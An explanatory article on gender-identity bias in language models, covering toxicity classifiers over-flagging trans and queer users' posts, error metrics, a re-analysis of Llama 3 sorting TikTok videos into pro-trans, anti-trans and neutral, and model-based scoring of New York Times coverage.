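# Gender-identity bias in how language models handle text about transgender people

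## What the bias is and how it is measured

Gender-identity bias in a language model is a consistent difference in how the model handles text by or about transgender people and comparable text by or about other people. A language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from very large amounts of writing. People use these models to moderate forums, sort posts by opinion, summarise news, write stories, sift job applications and answer questions, and researchers have looked for the bias in all of these tasks. They have repeatedly found that models treat being cisgender (having a gender identity that matches the sex recorded at birth) as the unstated norm.

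A Twitter user whose profile listed nonbinary pronouns wrote: "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". Detoxify, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity, rated the tweet highly toxic. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, found it in a collection of three million tweets by about 3,000 such users. "Queer" began as an insult, but many of the people it once targeted now use it for themselves. Most likely, that single word drove the score and the friendly sentence around it counted for little. Dorn and colleagues had searched for tweets that Detoxify scored high, so the example shows only that the error happens. To learn how often it happens, and whether it happens more to some people than to others, researchers have to count such errors.

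### People and words

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth. Nonbinary people have one that is not exclusively man or woman. Misgendering means referring to someone with pronouns or gendered words that do not match their gender identity.

Studies define their groups differently, which matters when comparing them. Dorn and colleagues study "gender-queer" people, an umbrella term for anyone whose gender identity falls outside social norms. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) uses a single LGBT category that doesn't separate gay people from transgender people. So a fair amount of the evidence about transgender people comes from studying a larger group that includes them.

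Cisnormativity is the assumption that everyone is, or ought to be, cisgender. The cisnormative default is a narrower, testable pattern in which a model treats cisgender people as the standard case when nothing in the text says so. Researchers often test for it by comparing unmarked text ("a neighbour") with marked text, which states someone's gender identity or sexuality ("a transgender neighbour"). A model's output would fit the default if its stories about "a neighbour" never featured a transgender person, or if its stories about "a transgender neighbour" were only ever about the neighbour being transgender.

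Most neighbours are cisgender, so a model that guesses a neighbour is cisgender will usually be right. Showing bias requires more than that guess, for instance evidence that the model keeps guessing "cisgender" after the text has said otherwise, or that it treats a neighbour described as transgender as strange.

### How a model assigns a label

Developers built older moderation tools such as Detoxify by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For these tools, the data were comments that people had rated for toxicity. The fine-tuned model takes a post and directly outputs a score. Newer systems mostly use a prompt, the text a user or developer gives the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms moving to this design as Perspective API, Google's long-running toxicity scorer, goes out of service. The prompt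 contains the moderation policy in ordinary language, the candidate labels and the post. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the system assigns the most probable label.

ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, makes the arithmetic easy to see. Its prompt asks whether a post violates a written policy. The model produces one raw score for "Yes", call it *y*, and one for "No", call it *n*, and converts them into a probability of violation:

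$$p = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+e^{n}}$$

If *y* is larger than *n* by 1, *p* is about 0.73. Chance and Chang use a threshold of 0.5, so they count that post as a violation. With three labels, the most probable one is still chosen, so a label with probability 0.36 beats two others at 0.32 each, and the printed answer doesn't show how small the margin was.

When a system returns a score, someone has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can matter as much as the model. Chance and Chang count a post as derogatory when Perspective's "identity attack" score reaches 0.7. Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) got the best results from the same score with a cut-off of 0.1 on *TIDEs*, a collection of 3,479 social-media posts labelled for transphobia. A post that scores 0.4 would be flagged at the second cut-off but not at the first.

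A zero-shot prompt gives the model a task without worked examples. Retrieval means finding relevant stored examples or definitions and adding them to the prompt.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a moderation model reads 200 posts, 50 of them hateful. The numbers are invented.

| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless, about transgender people | 12 | 18 | 30 |
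| Harmless, about anything else | 18 | 102 | 120 |

Suppose a model screens 200 posts, 50 of them hateful, and flags 70, of which 40 are hateful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 40 out of 70, or 57%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, 30 out of 150, or 20%. Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.67 here), which drops sharply if either is low. When a task has several labels, each label has its own precision and recall.

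The bias shows up only when the harmless posts are split by subject. The false-positive rate is then 40% for posts about transgender people (12 of 30) and 15% for the rest (18 of 120). Proebsting and colleagues measure this with a number they call speech suppression, which is the false-positive rate for one group divided by the rate for the whole dataset. Here it is 40% over 20%, or 2. They prefer a ratio to a difference because a ratio still shows a disparity when both rates are small. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the first group loses posts at twice the rate of the second.

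The overall rate includes the group's own posts, so a group that makes up much of the dataset pulls its own ratio towards 1. (Dividing by the rate for the other posts instead gives 2.7.) The measure also deliberately covers only text that a system should leave alone, as Proebsting and colleagues point out. A moderator that let most of the hateful posts through could therefore still score very well.

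Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the share of hateful text in the sample. For *Anti-trans hate in YouTube comments* (2026), a test by the European trans-rights organisation TGEU, two researchers read 1,626 comments under eleven videos and judged 163 of them, about 10%, hateful or discriminatory. In the TIDEs collection the transphobic share is 45%, because Lameiro and colleagues sought out places where such posts are common. If the invented model above kept the same recall and false-positive rate but was given a sample in which 10% of posts are hateful, its precision would fall from 57% to 31%. Precision figures from samples with different shares of hateful text therefore can't be compared directly.

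The figures also go out of date. Even Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit tested GPT-4o and small Llama and Gemma models, which are well behind the systems now in use.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Much of this research asks models to find neutral text, or to produce it, and the word does three different jobs.

"Neutral" can mean *irrelevant to the subject*. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (Leitner, Morstatter and Dorn, 2025) sorts videos into pro-trans, anti-trans and neutral. A video is neutral only if it makes no explicit or implicit reference to transgender or nonbinary people and has no implications for them as such. Any video that does concern them is labeled pro-trans or anti-trans. If a transgender woman mentions being transgender in a video about her hobby, the video counts as pro-trans, because the scheme treats living openly as a celebration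 of trans existence. Leitner and colleagues argue that coverage giving "both sides" equal standing can equate views that do very different amounts of damage, and they don't want such coverage labeled neutral. As a result, a plain report of a court date doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. TGEU's researchers avoided this problem by separating "neutral" from "off-topic", alongside categories for supportive, negative, hateful and unclear.

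Neutral can also mean *calm in tone*, as opposed to sensational. Sensational text is presented to provoke more shock or controversy than the facts warrant. Text with a calm tone can still express a strong opinion, as when a columnist argues in even prose for banning transgender women from a sport or for admitting them.

It can also mean *taking no side in a dispute*, which is roughly what people mean when they ask for a neutral chatbot. This is hard to do just by leaving out opinions, because word choice alone can reveal a side. One writer may say "trans woman" and another "biological male" about the same person.

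"Neutral" can mean calm in tone, taking no side, or irrelevant to the topic, so a model can be right about "neutral" in one sense and wrong in another on the same text. A news item saying that a tribunal will hear a case about hospital changing rooms in May is calm and takes no side, but it is relevant. A gardener's angry post about slugs is irrelevant and takes no side, but it isn't calm. If the gardener adds that she is transgender, her post counts as pro-trans under the TikTok scheme, even though she has said nothing about any dispute.

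### Erasure, portrayal and allocation

Some of the harm researchers describe is erasure, which broadly means that a system leaves out a group or fails to recognise it where it should. Erasure is hard to measure because every text leaves out nearly everything, so researchers have to decide when a group should have been included. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) try to make this judgement more precise in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing) by listing six things that anyone who alleges erasure has to state.

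Their example is a news summary reporting that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The *object of analysis* is the summary, and the *target*, the thing erased, is the role of the police. The *base knowledge* is whatever the summary ought to reflect, here the article. The *background conditions* are social or historical patterns that one does not want to reproduce, here a habit in news reporting of playing down police violence. The *alternative*, "police officers shot and killed him", reproduces that pattern less. The *de-emphasis* is the difference between the two versions, here wording that hides who fired. Erasure occurs when the object plays down the target compared with an alternative that reflects the same base knowledge and reproduces less of the background pattern.

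The definition carries over easily to gender identity. If an article about a nonbinary councillor uses "they" throughout and a summary of it uses "she", the target is the councillor's identity, the background condition is a long habit of treating nonbinary people as men or women, and the alternative is the same summary with "they". Liu and colleagues say that misgendering can erase the individual and also transgender and nonbinary people as a group, whom it treats as illegitimate. If the article never mentions anyone's gender, a summary that leaves it out erases nothing, because the base knowledge contained nothing to erase. The definition therefore does not imply that more mention is always better.

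Choosing the background conditions and the alternative requires moral judgements that the definition can't settle, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They reviewed nine earlier NLP papers on erasure and found that researchers rarely specified what a better output would have been and were sometimes vague about the injustice they had in mind. Two people can agree on what a summary says and still disagree about whether it erases someone, but they can use the six components to identify where they disagree.

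Erasure is a representational harm, the term researchers use for harm done through portrayal. The UK government's guidance *LLM Bias* describes these harms as misrepresenting groups through negative portrayals or incomplete coverage, and gives ignoring nonbinary identities as an example. It separates them from allocational harms, in which a model's output affects who gets something, such as a job, medical care or a loan. A researcher can show unequal allocation by changing one detail in an application, such as a pronoun, and counting how often the decision changes. To assess portrayal, someone has to read the text and judge it.

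The wrongly flagged tweet about a coworker falls between the two. The flag labels an ordinary remark as abuse, and if a platform acts on it, the author also loses an audience.

### Who decides the right answer

Calculating precision, recall and false-positive rates requires a set of correct labels, but people have to supply the labels for this subject, and they often disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the communities that three slurs target to annotate 300 posts. Agreement within each community ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators had no training, by design. Leitner and colleagues gave their two annotators, both members of the research team, a shared codebook, and the pair reached 0.64 on a similar scale over 50 videos. A codebook makes labels consistent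 but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

The TIDEs annotators initially disagreed about 543 posts, roughly one in six, and resolved the disagreements by discussion. In one post, a commenter could not see why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator read this as misgendering a transgender woman, the other as defending a transgender man. They agreed on "transphobic", reasoning that either way the commenter was judging a person's gender by appearance. That label is defensible, but it is a judgment call, and any model that reads the post as a defense will be penalized.

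Most of this research treats people's own descriptions of their gender identity as correct. The TIDEs annotators were all transgender or nonbinary, and their codebook lists misgendering as a form of transphobia. Lameiro and colleagues defend this choice of annotators by arguing that people who face this hostility have the most practice recognising it. Gender-critical feminists and many social conservatives reject self-description as the standard and hold that words like "woman" and "he" should follow sex. On their view, a post that calls a transgender woman "he" is accurate, so a model that flags it has produced a false positive. (Which standard a chatbot should follow is a separate dispute.) Adopting their standard would change the correct labels for such posts, and therefore the error rates of every model tested on them. The label for the tweet about the coworker would stay the same, because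 the tweet is harmless on either view.

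## How a model sorts posts into pro-trans, anti-trans and neutral

Researchers studying how a platform's users talk about transgender people use language models to sort posts when there are too many to read. Leitner and colleagues tried this on TikTok videos with Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Without guidance, Llama 3 called most of the videos neutral, including more than half of those that annotators had labelled pro-trans. The team suggested that cisnormativity might be the cause. Their published figures are enough to estimate how the model labelled each kind of video, and those estimates support this explanation only weakly.

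### The videos and the labels

The team started with hashtags that they associated with prominent trans users and anti-trans figures on Twitter, then added others that appeared alongside them on TikTok. The final list had 26 pro-trans hashtags (such as #transisbeautiful) and 41 anti-trans ones (such as #savewomenssports). Some of the anti-trans hashtags are coded, such as #ywnbaw ("you will never be a woman"), because TikTok often returns nothing for explicit slurs. Searches on the whole list returned 59,860 videos.

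Llama 3 worked only from text. For each video, it received a transcript made by OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper, followed by the video maker's description. The team could not download about a third of the videos but kept them because the description alone often made the attitude clear.

For the test they drew 300 videos at random: 100 with only pro-trans hashtags, 100 with only anti-trans ones and 100 with both. One annotator labelled all 300 and the second only the 50 used to check agreement, so the "correct" answers are mostly one person's. Their agreement score of 0.64 is easier to judge as a count. The score is a kappa:

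$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of posts on which two people agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. If both annotators used the three main labels about as often as the full sample suggests, $p_e$ is 0.40, and a kappa of 0.64 means that they agreed on roughly 39 of the 50 videos. A model that agreed with the main annotator on 78% of videos would therefore be doing about as well as the second annotator did.

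The codebook has two levels, stance and subcategory. Pro-trans videos can fall under celebration of trans existence, refutation of anti-trans rhetoric, or connection to broader liberation (linking trans rights to causes such as anti-racism). Anti-trans videos can be labelled by target and by source. The target labels are transmisogyny (hostility towards trans women and other transfeminine people), anti-transmasculinity (hostility towards trans men and other transmasculine people), and exorsexism (the idea that everyone must be exclusively male or female). The source can be the political right, trans-exclusionary radical feminists, or trans people themselves. The team did not label the source of pro-trans videos, partly to avoid singling out users as trans. A video can carry several of these labels or none. Neutral has a single subcategory, "irrelevant".

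The annotators labelled 160 videos pro-trans, 52 anti-trans and 88 neutral. The neutral videos have nothing to do with trans people, but they share hashtags with videos that do, because every video in the sample had at least one hashtag from the lists. People use #groomer, for instance, both to attack trans people and to post videos of groomed dogs, though the team tried to filter out the dog videos.

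### What Llama 3 did without help

The team wrote eight zero-shot prompts asking for one of the three labels, ran all eight on each video and combined the answers. In two further runs they added retrieved material to the best single prompt. They reported precision, recall and accuracy instead of counts, but few sets of whole numbers fit all the rounded figures. These do:

| Setup | Called pro-trans | Called anti-trans | Called neutral | Accuracy |
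|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 160 | 52 | 88 | |
| Llama 3 alone | 51 (44 right) | 74 (32 right) | 175 (65 right) | 0.47 |
| With examples | 106 (93 right) | 76 (30 right) | 118 (60 right) | 0.61 |
| With examples and codebook | 133 (121 right) | 94 (35 right) | 73 (45 right) | 0.67 |

(Multiplying 160 by the published recall of 0.28 gives 45, not 44. But 44 also fits the published precision, and with it the first run adds up to exactly 300. A few other entries could be off by one.)

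On its own, Llama 3 labelled 175 videos neutral, when only 88 of all the videos were. Its accuracy was 0.47, lower than the 0.53 a program would get by labelling every video pro-trans. The comparison is a little unfair, because that program would find none of the 52 anti-trans videos and Llama 3 found 32, but it does show how badly Llama 3 did on pro-trans videos, the largest group.

Llama 3 mislabelled 116 of the 160 pro-trans videos. It labelled 90 to 97 of those 116 neutral and the rest anti-trans, though the published figures don't determine the exact split. It also labelled 13 to 20 of the 52 anti-trans videos neutral. Llama 3 therefore leaned towards neutral on both sides, but more so on pro-trans videos, labelling 56% to 61% of them neutral, compared with 25% to 38% of the anti-trans ones.

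### The videos with no subcategory

Leitner and colleagues also report recall for each subcategory. Llama 3 alone found 0.38 of the celebrations, 0.44 of the refutations and 0.57 of the videos that connect trans rights to other causes. All three figures are above the 0.28 for pro-trans videos as a whole, which is possible because the subcategories overlap and don't cover every pro-trans video.

The team give each subcategory's "proportion of sample", and the nine proportions add up to exactly 1.00. They are almost certainly shares of all the subcategory labels rather than of videos, because the 88 neutral videos have none of these labels and others have several. The recall figures then show how many videos are in each subcategory. For the "connection" videos, recall in the three runs was 0.57, 0.71 and 0.71, or 4/7, 5/7 and 5/7, so there were seven of them. The same reasoning gives 36 refutations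 and about 97 celebrations.

That makes 140 labels for 160 pro-trans videos, so at least 20 videos had no subcategory. The real number is higher, because the 44 videos that Llama 3 classified correctly had 57 of the labels (37 + 16 + 4), and at least 13 of those were extra labels on videos that already had one. So at most 127 videos had a label, and at least 33 had none. Llama 3 classified at most seven of those 33 or more videos correctly.

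Leitner and colleagues don't describe these videos. By elimination, they are videos about trans people that the annotator judged pro-trans but that don't celebrate trans life, answer an attack, or draw a link to another cause. A video explaining how to change the name on a passport might fit, though many people would call it neutral.

The same arithmetic shows that some of the anti-trans subcategories are small. The anti-transmasculinity group has 17 videos, the group from trans-exclusionary radical feminists has five, and the group from trans people themselves has two. When recall for that last group rises from 0.50 to 1.00, the model has found one more video. Llama 3's recall was 0.80 for the radical-feminist videos and 0.53 for the anti-transmasculine ones, but with groups this small the gap could easily be chance.

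### What examples and definitions changed

For the second run, the team built a database of labelled examples. Their retrieval software, LlamaIndex, converted each example and the video being tested into vectors (lists of numbers). It compared the video with each example by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts are very similar, and added as many as three matching examples to the prompt. For the third run, the database also held the codebook, with one entry per definition. Because the software retrieves only the closest entries, the prompt to Llama 3 would not necessarily have included the definition of "neutral" when it was relevant.

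Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.61 with examples, and to 0.67 when the codebook was added. Over the same steps, recall for celebrations rose from 0.38 to 0.61 and then to 0.80.

This improvement came with more errors on the neutral videos. Llama 3 alone labelled 65 of the 88 correctly, but with the examples and codebook it labelled only 45 correctly. Of the 43 it now mislabelled, at most 12 were labelled pro-trans, because it wrongly gave that label to only 12 videos in all. It must therefore have labelled at least 31 neutral videos anti-trans, up from between 16 and 23. Nearly two thirds of its anti-trans labels were wrong. Leitner and colleagues acknowledge the increase in errors and suggest that hashtags with two uses may have caused it, such as #protectthechildren, which also appears in campaigns against child sexual abuse. They also say that some of the annotations may be wrong.

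A simpler possible cause is that the database held pro-trans and anti-trans examples but no neutral ones, so every example the software fetched carried one of those two labels. A model that imitates its examples will then label videos neutral less often, whatever they are about. Since pro-trans videos made up more than half of the sample, a general shift away from neutral would raise accuracy.

Drift can't explain most of the gain, though. Between the first and third runs, the number of pro-trans labels rose by 82 and the number of correct pro-trans labels rose by 77. If Llama 3 had moved videos from neutral to pro-trans at random, only about half of the moves would have been correct.

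The prompt may also have contained the answers, which would be more worrying. Leitner and colleagues describe only one labelled set, the 300 test videos, and don't mention removing a video from the database before classifying it. If they left it in, the closest match to each video would have been the video itself, label included. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because it would also have helped Llama 3 find the anti-trans videos, and with examples it found two fewer of them than before. A smaller problem is that the first run combined eight prompts, while the later two used only the one that had scored best on the same 300 videos. Part of the improvement may come from that change.

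The team then used the third version to label accounts in two networks of TikTok users. They found about five anti-trans accounts for every pro-trans one among users who tag or reply to each other, and about 2.5 for every one among users who make "duets" and "stitches", videos that incorporate someone else's clip. On the 300 test videos, the same version labeled 94 as anti-trans when 52 were, and 133 as pro-trans when 160 were. The real ratios are therefore probably less lopsided, though how much less depends on the mix of videos in the networks. Leitner and colleagues relied on the same labels when they concluded that anti-trans accounts attack pro-trans users more than they talk among themselves.

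### Bias, or a definition the model didn't have

Leitner and colleagues explain the lean towards neutral as "potentially exemplifying cis-normativity", which in their view both sensationalises trans existence and makes it invisible.

The test did not measure sensationalism. "Sensational" was not one of the labels, and nobody assessed the tone of the videos or of Llama 3's output.

A more serious possibility is that the model makes trans people invisible. Under the codebook, a model that gives the label "neutral" to an openly trans woman's video about restoring a motorbike has missed something she said about herself. But the team reports adding the codebook's definitions to the prompt only in the third run. In the first, Llama 3 had to supply its own meaning for "neutral", and the usual meaning in this kind of work differs from the codebook's. *IssueBench* (2025), a study of political slant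 in text that models write, counts plain descriptions of an issue as neutral, along with balanced accounts of its pros and cons. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses "neutral" for both unrelated text and text that merely reports information.

Under either definition, the motorbike video is neutral because its maker isn't arguing for anything. Calling it neutral doesn't deny that she is trans. Arguably, a reader without prejudice would also treat it as neutral.

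The retrieval results give this explanation some support, though the numbers are small and come from a single test. If the missing definition was the problem, the codebook should have helped most with labels that depend on it. Between the second and third runs, Llama 3 found about 19 more of the 97 celebrations but only two more of the 36 refutations. A refutation takes a side under any definition, so the codebook had less to add.

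Although "neutral" was left undefined, some of Llama 3's labels were wrong under any reasonable definition. On its own, the model missed 20 of the 36 refutations and labelled at least 19 pro-trans videos anti-trans. Some refutations quote the attack they answer, which may have misled Llama 3 because its transcripts didn't mark who was speaking. Leitner and colleagues suspect that marking the speakers would help. If the annotators watched the videos, they also had visual evidence that Llama 3 lacked.

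Llama 3 may also avoid taking sides on any political subject. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, gave the 8-billion-parameter version posts for or against politicians, abortion, gay rights and marijuana, and told it to answer only "favor" or "against". It gave some other answer for 37% to 64% of the posts, depending on the collection. GPT-3.5 did so for fewer than 1%. In the TikTok test, Llama 3 called 110 of the 212 pro-trans or anti-trans videos neutral. That is 52%, which is within the range Dubreuil and colleagues found for subjects mostly unrelated to gender.

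However, a general tendency to choose "neutral" should affect both sides about equally, and Llama 3 called pro-trans videos neutral at least 1.4 times as often as anti-trans ones. The codebook's definition could easily explain this gap, because an insult is obviously a stance, while being openly trans counts as one only under that definition. The gap would also appear if the model recognized that a video was about trans people only when it involved a fight about them. The published figures can't separate these two explanations.

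The missing definition and Llama 3's tendency to choose neutral probably explain most of the lean. Cisnormativity may also contribute, but this is unproven. The celebration category mixes explicit celebrations with videos in which people simply mention being trans while doing something else, and Llama 3 missed about 60 of the category's 97 videos. Someone with access to those 60 could sort them into the two kinds in an afternoon, which would help explain the misses. If most are explicit celebrations, the model was wrong under any definition, but if most are closer to the motorbike video, its labels mainly reflect a different definition from the annotators'.

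Another good test would be to change the group, for example by having the maker of the motorbike video mention being deaf and making the labels pro-deaf, anti-deaf and neutral. If the model answers "neutral" just as often, its lean has little to do with gender identity in particular.

Leitner and colleagues also link the low recall on celebrations to models' trouble with in-group language, which Dorn and colleagues had found earlier. That may well play a part, but Leitner and colleagues didn't compare videos that use such language with videos in plain words.

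### Other tests and newer models

Leitner and colleagues presented their study at the ACM Web Science Conference in May 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun of it on models from 2025 or 2026.

In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) come closest to this three-way sorting. They collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, and had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each one as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. "Neutral" and "irrelevant" are separate labels, so it is clear that neither includes the other.

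Neutral was still the hardest label. With a zero-shot prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.65 to 0.72 on positive comments, depending on whose labels counted as correct, 0.54 to 0.58 on irrelevant ones, and 0.32 to 0.34 on neutral ones. Llama 3 scored only 0.17 to 0.21 on neutral comments. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on such comments helped much more with the irrelevant label than with the neutral one. On a separate set of 250 comments, the fine-tuned model scored 0.93 on irrelevant comments but no more than 0.36 on neutral ones.

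Models can learn to recognise text unrelated to LGBTQ+ people, but they have much more difficulty with neutral text about them. Neutral comments were rare in Pofcher and colleagues' data, which makes the label harder to learn, and people also disagreed about how to label the comments (kappa was 0.43 across all four labels). F1 scores don't show whether a model used "neutral" too often or too rarely, so these results can't confirm the lean that Llama 3 showed on TikTok. The comments also concern gay, lesbian and bisexual people as well as trans people.

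The evidence on recent models comes from studies of other subjects. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,584 Chinese conversations, using a prompt that defined "neutral". GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition only 35 times but made 620 errors involving the neutral label. Claude Sonnet 5 confused support with opposition 101 times and made 609 errors involving neutral. On single English texts, by contrast, both models did best on the neutral label.

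GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 can usually identify which side a speaker is on. In conversations, most of their errors are in judging whether the speaker is taking a side at all. Nobody appears to have measured whether they make this error more often with trans people's posts than with comparable posts by others.

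## Using models to judge whether news coverage is neutral or sensational

Researchers also use language models to score news articles for tone and framing. Framing is the choice of which parts of a subject to emphasize. Two reports of the same court case can contain the same facts, but one may open with the family who sued and the other with the doctors who disagree.

To score articles with a language model, a researcher writes a rubric, a list of questions with fixed answers. One question might be how much an article presents its subject as a conflict, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (throughout). For each article, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rubric and the article, and the model returns a score for each question. The researcher then averages the scores by month or year.

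A good rubric asks about tone and framing separately, because a calm article can still take a side.

### The New York Times analysis

In June 2026 Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights attorney who teaches at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, published an analysis of 12 years of New York Times coverage of transgender issues. It appeared in The Dissident, her own independent outlet. She had long believed that the coverage had changed but "couldn't prove it", according to PinkNews' *Study claims New York Times helped create political controversy over trans rights* (2026).

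Victor Wynne's *How the New York Times changed its coverage of trans people* reproduces her account of the method. She collected every article the Times had filed under its tag for transgender issues, then searched for terms such as "gender dysphoria" and "gender ideology" to find others. This gave her 3,242 articles from January 2014 to early 2026, or about 270 a year. She took the text from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Three small, cheap models then scored each article separately: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B.

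Caraballo also ran VADER, an older program that scores text from a list of positive and negative words. She found that the language models were better at interpreting words in context, as Pixel Envy's post of the same title notes. For example, a word list would score a respectful obituary for a murdered transgender woman as very negative because it is full of words like "killed" and "grief".

The fullest press account, in The Advocate, reports that protective framing became less common, opponents of transgender rights became more prominent, more articles presented the subject as a conflict, and coverage of health care changed most sharply. Caraballo dates the shift to 2022. She describes the framing from 2014 to 2017 as rights-based and the coverage from 2018 to 2021 as quieter and more neutral. Kottke.org describes the coverage as becoming less "affirming/protective" and more "skeptical/restrictive",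 which are probably labels from the rubric.

The Advocate reports the direction of these changes but not their size, how often the three models agreed with one another, or how often human readers agreed with the models. Wells writes in *New analysis claims New York Times shifted its coverage of transgender issues* that Caraballo has published her data and methodology, so outsiders can examine the models' scores. Comparing the models with people would require trained readers to score a few hundred of the articles, ideally with the dates removed.

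If the labels are the ones Kottke.org mentions, they don't measure bias directly. An article about a medical review that found weak evidence for a treatment is sceptical. Whether it is also biased depends on how good the review is and what the reporter left out. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, told The Advocate that the Times is wrong to describe gender-affirming care as "the subject of a fierce debate", because every major medical association supports it. The Times says it helps readers understand debates over that care. Even if a model found every article that uses the phrase, GLAAD and the Times would still disagree about what the count meant.

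The Times rejected the analysis after The Advocate published its story. Danielle Rhoades Ha, the paper's senior vice president of communications, said it "shows a fundamental misunderstanding of our journalism and how it works". She argued that such studies take words, sentences and headlines in isolation and ignore the expertise and context that journalists bring to a story. Caraballo's models scored the text of whole articles, so the charge of isolation doesn't fit her analysis. But a model has only the finished text to work from, without access to what a reporter checked or which interviews people declined to give.

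Caraballo accepts that a model's score is not a definitive judgment of any single story. She also says that individual stories usually contain no factual errors, so arguing about them one at a time accomplishes nothing. She bases her case on the coverage as a whole, saying, "I'm looking at the aggregate, and the trend lines are clear."

### What averaging removes

Averaging many scores reduces random error. If the scores for individual articles are typically off by one point on a five-point scale, and those errors are random, the average over 270 articles will typically be off by only about 0.06 points.

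Averaging does nothing about an error that always points the same way. Call that error *b* and the true average score *T*. The change that a researcher measures between an early and a late year is then

$$(T_{\text{late}} - T_{\text{early}}) + (b_{\text{late}} - b_{\text{early}})$$

If the model's bias, *b*, is the same in both years, it cancels out of the comparison. A model that scores every article about transgender people one point too negative will still get the trend right. The measured trend is wrong only if *b* changes, which could happen if the newspaper began to publish more of the kind of article that models misjudge.

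Using three models protects against one model's individual errors, but not against a bias they all share. Developers train their models on much the same web text, so shared mistakes are likely. If all three misjudge the same 30% of articles in the same way, they can agree on every article and still be wrong about 30%.

The models' scores may also reflect criticism of the newspaper that appeared in their training data. In 2023 hundreds of the newspaper's contributors and supporters signed open letters criticising its coverage. A model that recognises "The Battle Over Gender Therapy", the 2022 magazine article that Caraballo treats as a turning point, might score it partly on what critics wrote about it. A simple test would be to remove the headlines, names and dates from a sample of articles and score them again.

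A bigger difficulty is that the subjects in the news changed as well. Here is an invented example in which a newspaper treats each subject in exactly the same way in both years:

| Subject | Share of articles, 2016 | Share of articles, 2024 | Protective framing, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives and culture | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| Law and medicine | 40% | 75% | 30% |

The overall share of articles with protective framing falls from 54% to 40%, purely because the paper runs more stories about law and medicine.

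Rhoades Ha similarly says that the volume of coverage reflects events such as lawsuits, medical studies and proposed laws. There were certainly more of these to report. By Caraballo's own count, about five states had banned gender-affirming care for minors when the magazine article appeared, and 27 have now. Caraballo would reply that choosing subjects is also an editorial decision. She argues that the paper ran fewer stories about ordinary transgender lives, and that it put doubts about youth care on its front page while putting coverage of the bills themselves further back. Both Rhoades Ha and Caraballo could be right. Calculating the trend separately within each subject in Caraballo's data would show how much of the change comes from the mix of subjects. Finding out how much of that mix was the paper's own choice would require scoring other newspapers that had the same events to cover.

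Assigned Media's *The New York Times Quotes Trans People Less Often* makes that kind of comparison, but of quotations rather than tone. It covers ten outlets from 1 January to 25 April 2026. The Times published 60 news stories mainly about transgender issues, and 12 of them (20%) quoted a transgender person or a transgender advocacy organisation. Several other outlets were near 30%. Rhoades Ha said that stories that mention a topic only briefly may not quote someone from the group, but that can't explain the 20% figure, because all 60 stories were mainly about transgender issues. The numbers are small, though, and the Times would also have reached 30% if six more of its 60 stories had included such a quotation.

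Two people can check a count of quotations and get the same answer, but models still make mistakes with them. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 models on finding and categorising the sources in 43 news articles, which trained students had already annotated with high agreement. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy on one of the identification tasks. Such errors matter for Caraballo's finding that opponents became more prominent, because it depends on her models identifying who is speaking and on whose behalf.

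### How well models recognise framing

Early evidence on framing was discouraging. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, gave GPT-4 and two other kinds of model 2,594 headlines about gun violence in the United States and asked whether each was "framed". GPT-4 often mistook emotional language for framing bias, and had trouble distinguishing headlines that report someone's real grief from those that use emotion to push the reader towards a view.

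Pastorino and colleagues published F1 and accuracy for each prompt, and about half of the headlines counted as framed. That is enough to estimate GPT-4's errors:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy | Framed headlines found | Unframed headlines wrongly called framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 58% | 77% | 60% |
| With a definition of framing | 64% | 68% | 41% |
| With two examples | 66% | 48% | 16% |
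| With eight varied examples and a request to explain | 67% | 79% | 45% |

Accuracy barely changes after the first row, but the false-positive rate ranges from 16% to 60% on the same headlines. A claim that "a model found 60% of coverage to be biased" therefore means very little without the prompt. Caraballo's design is more reliable in this respect because she asked the same questions about every article.

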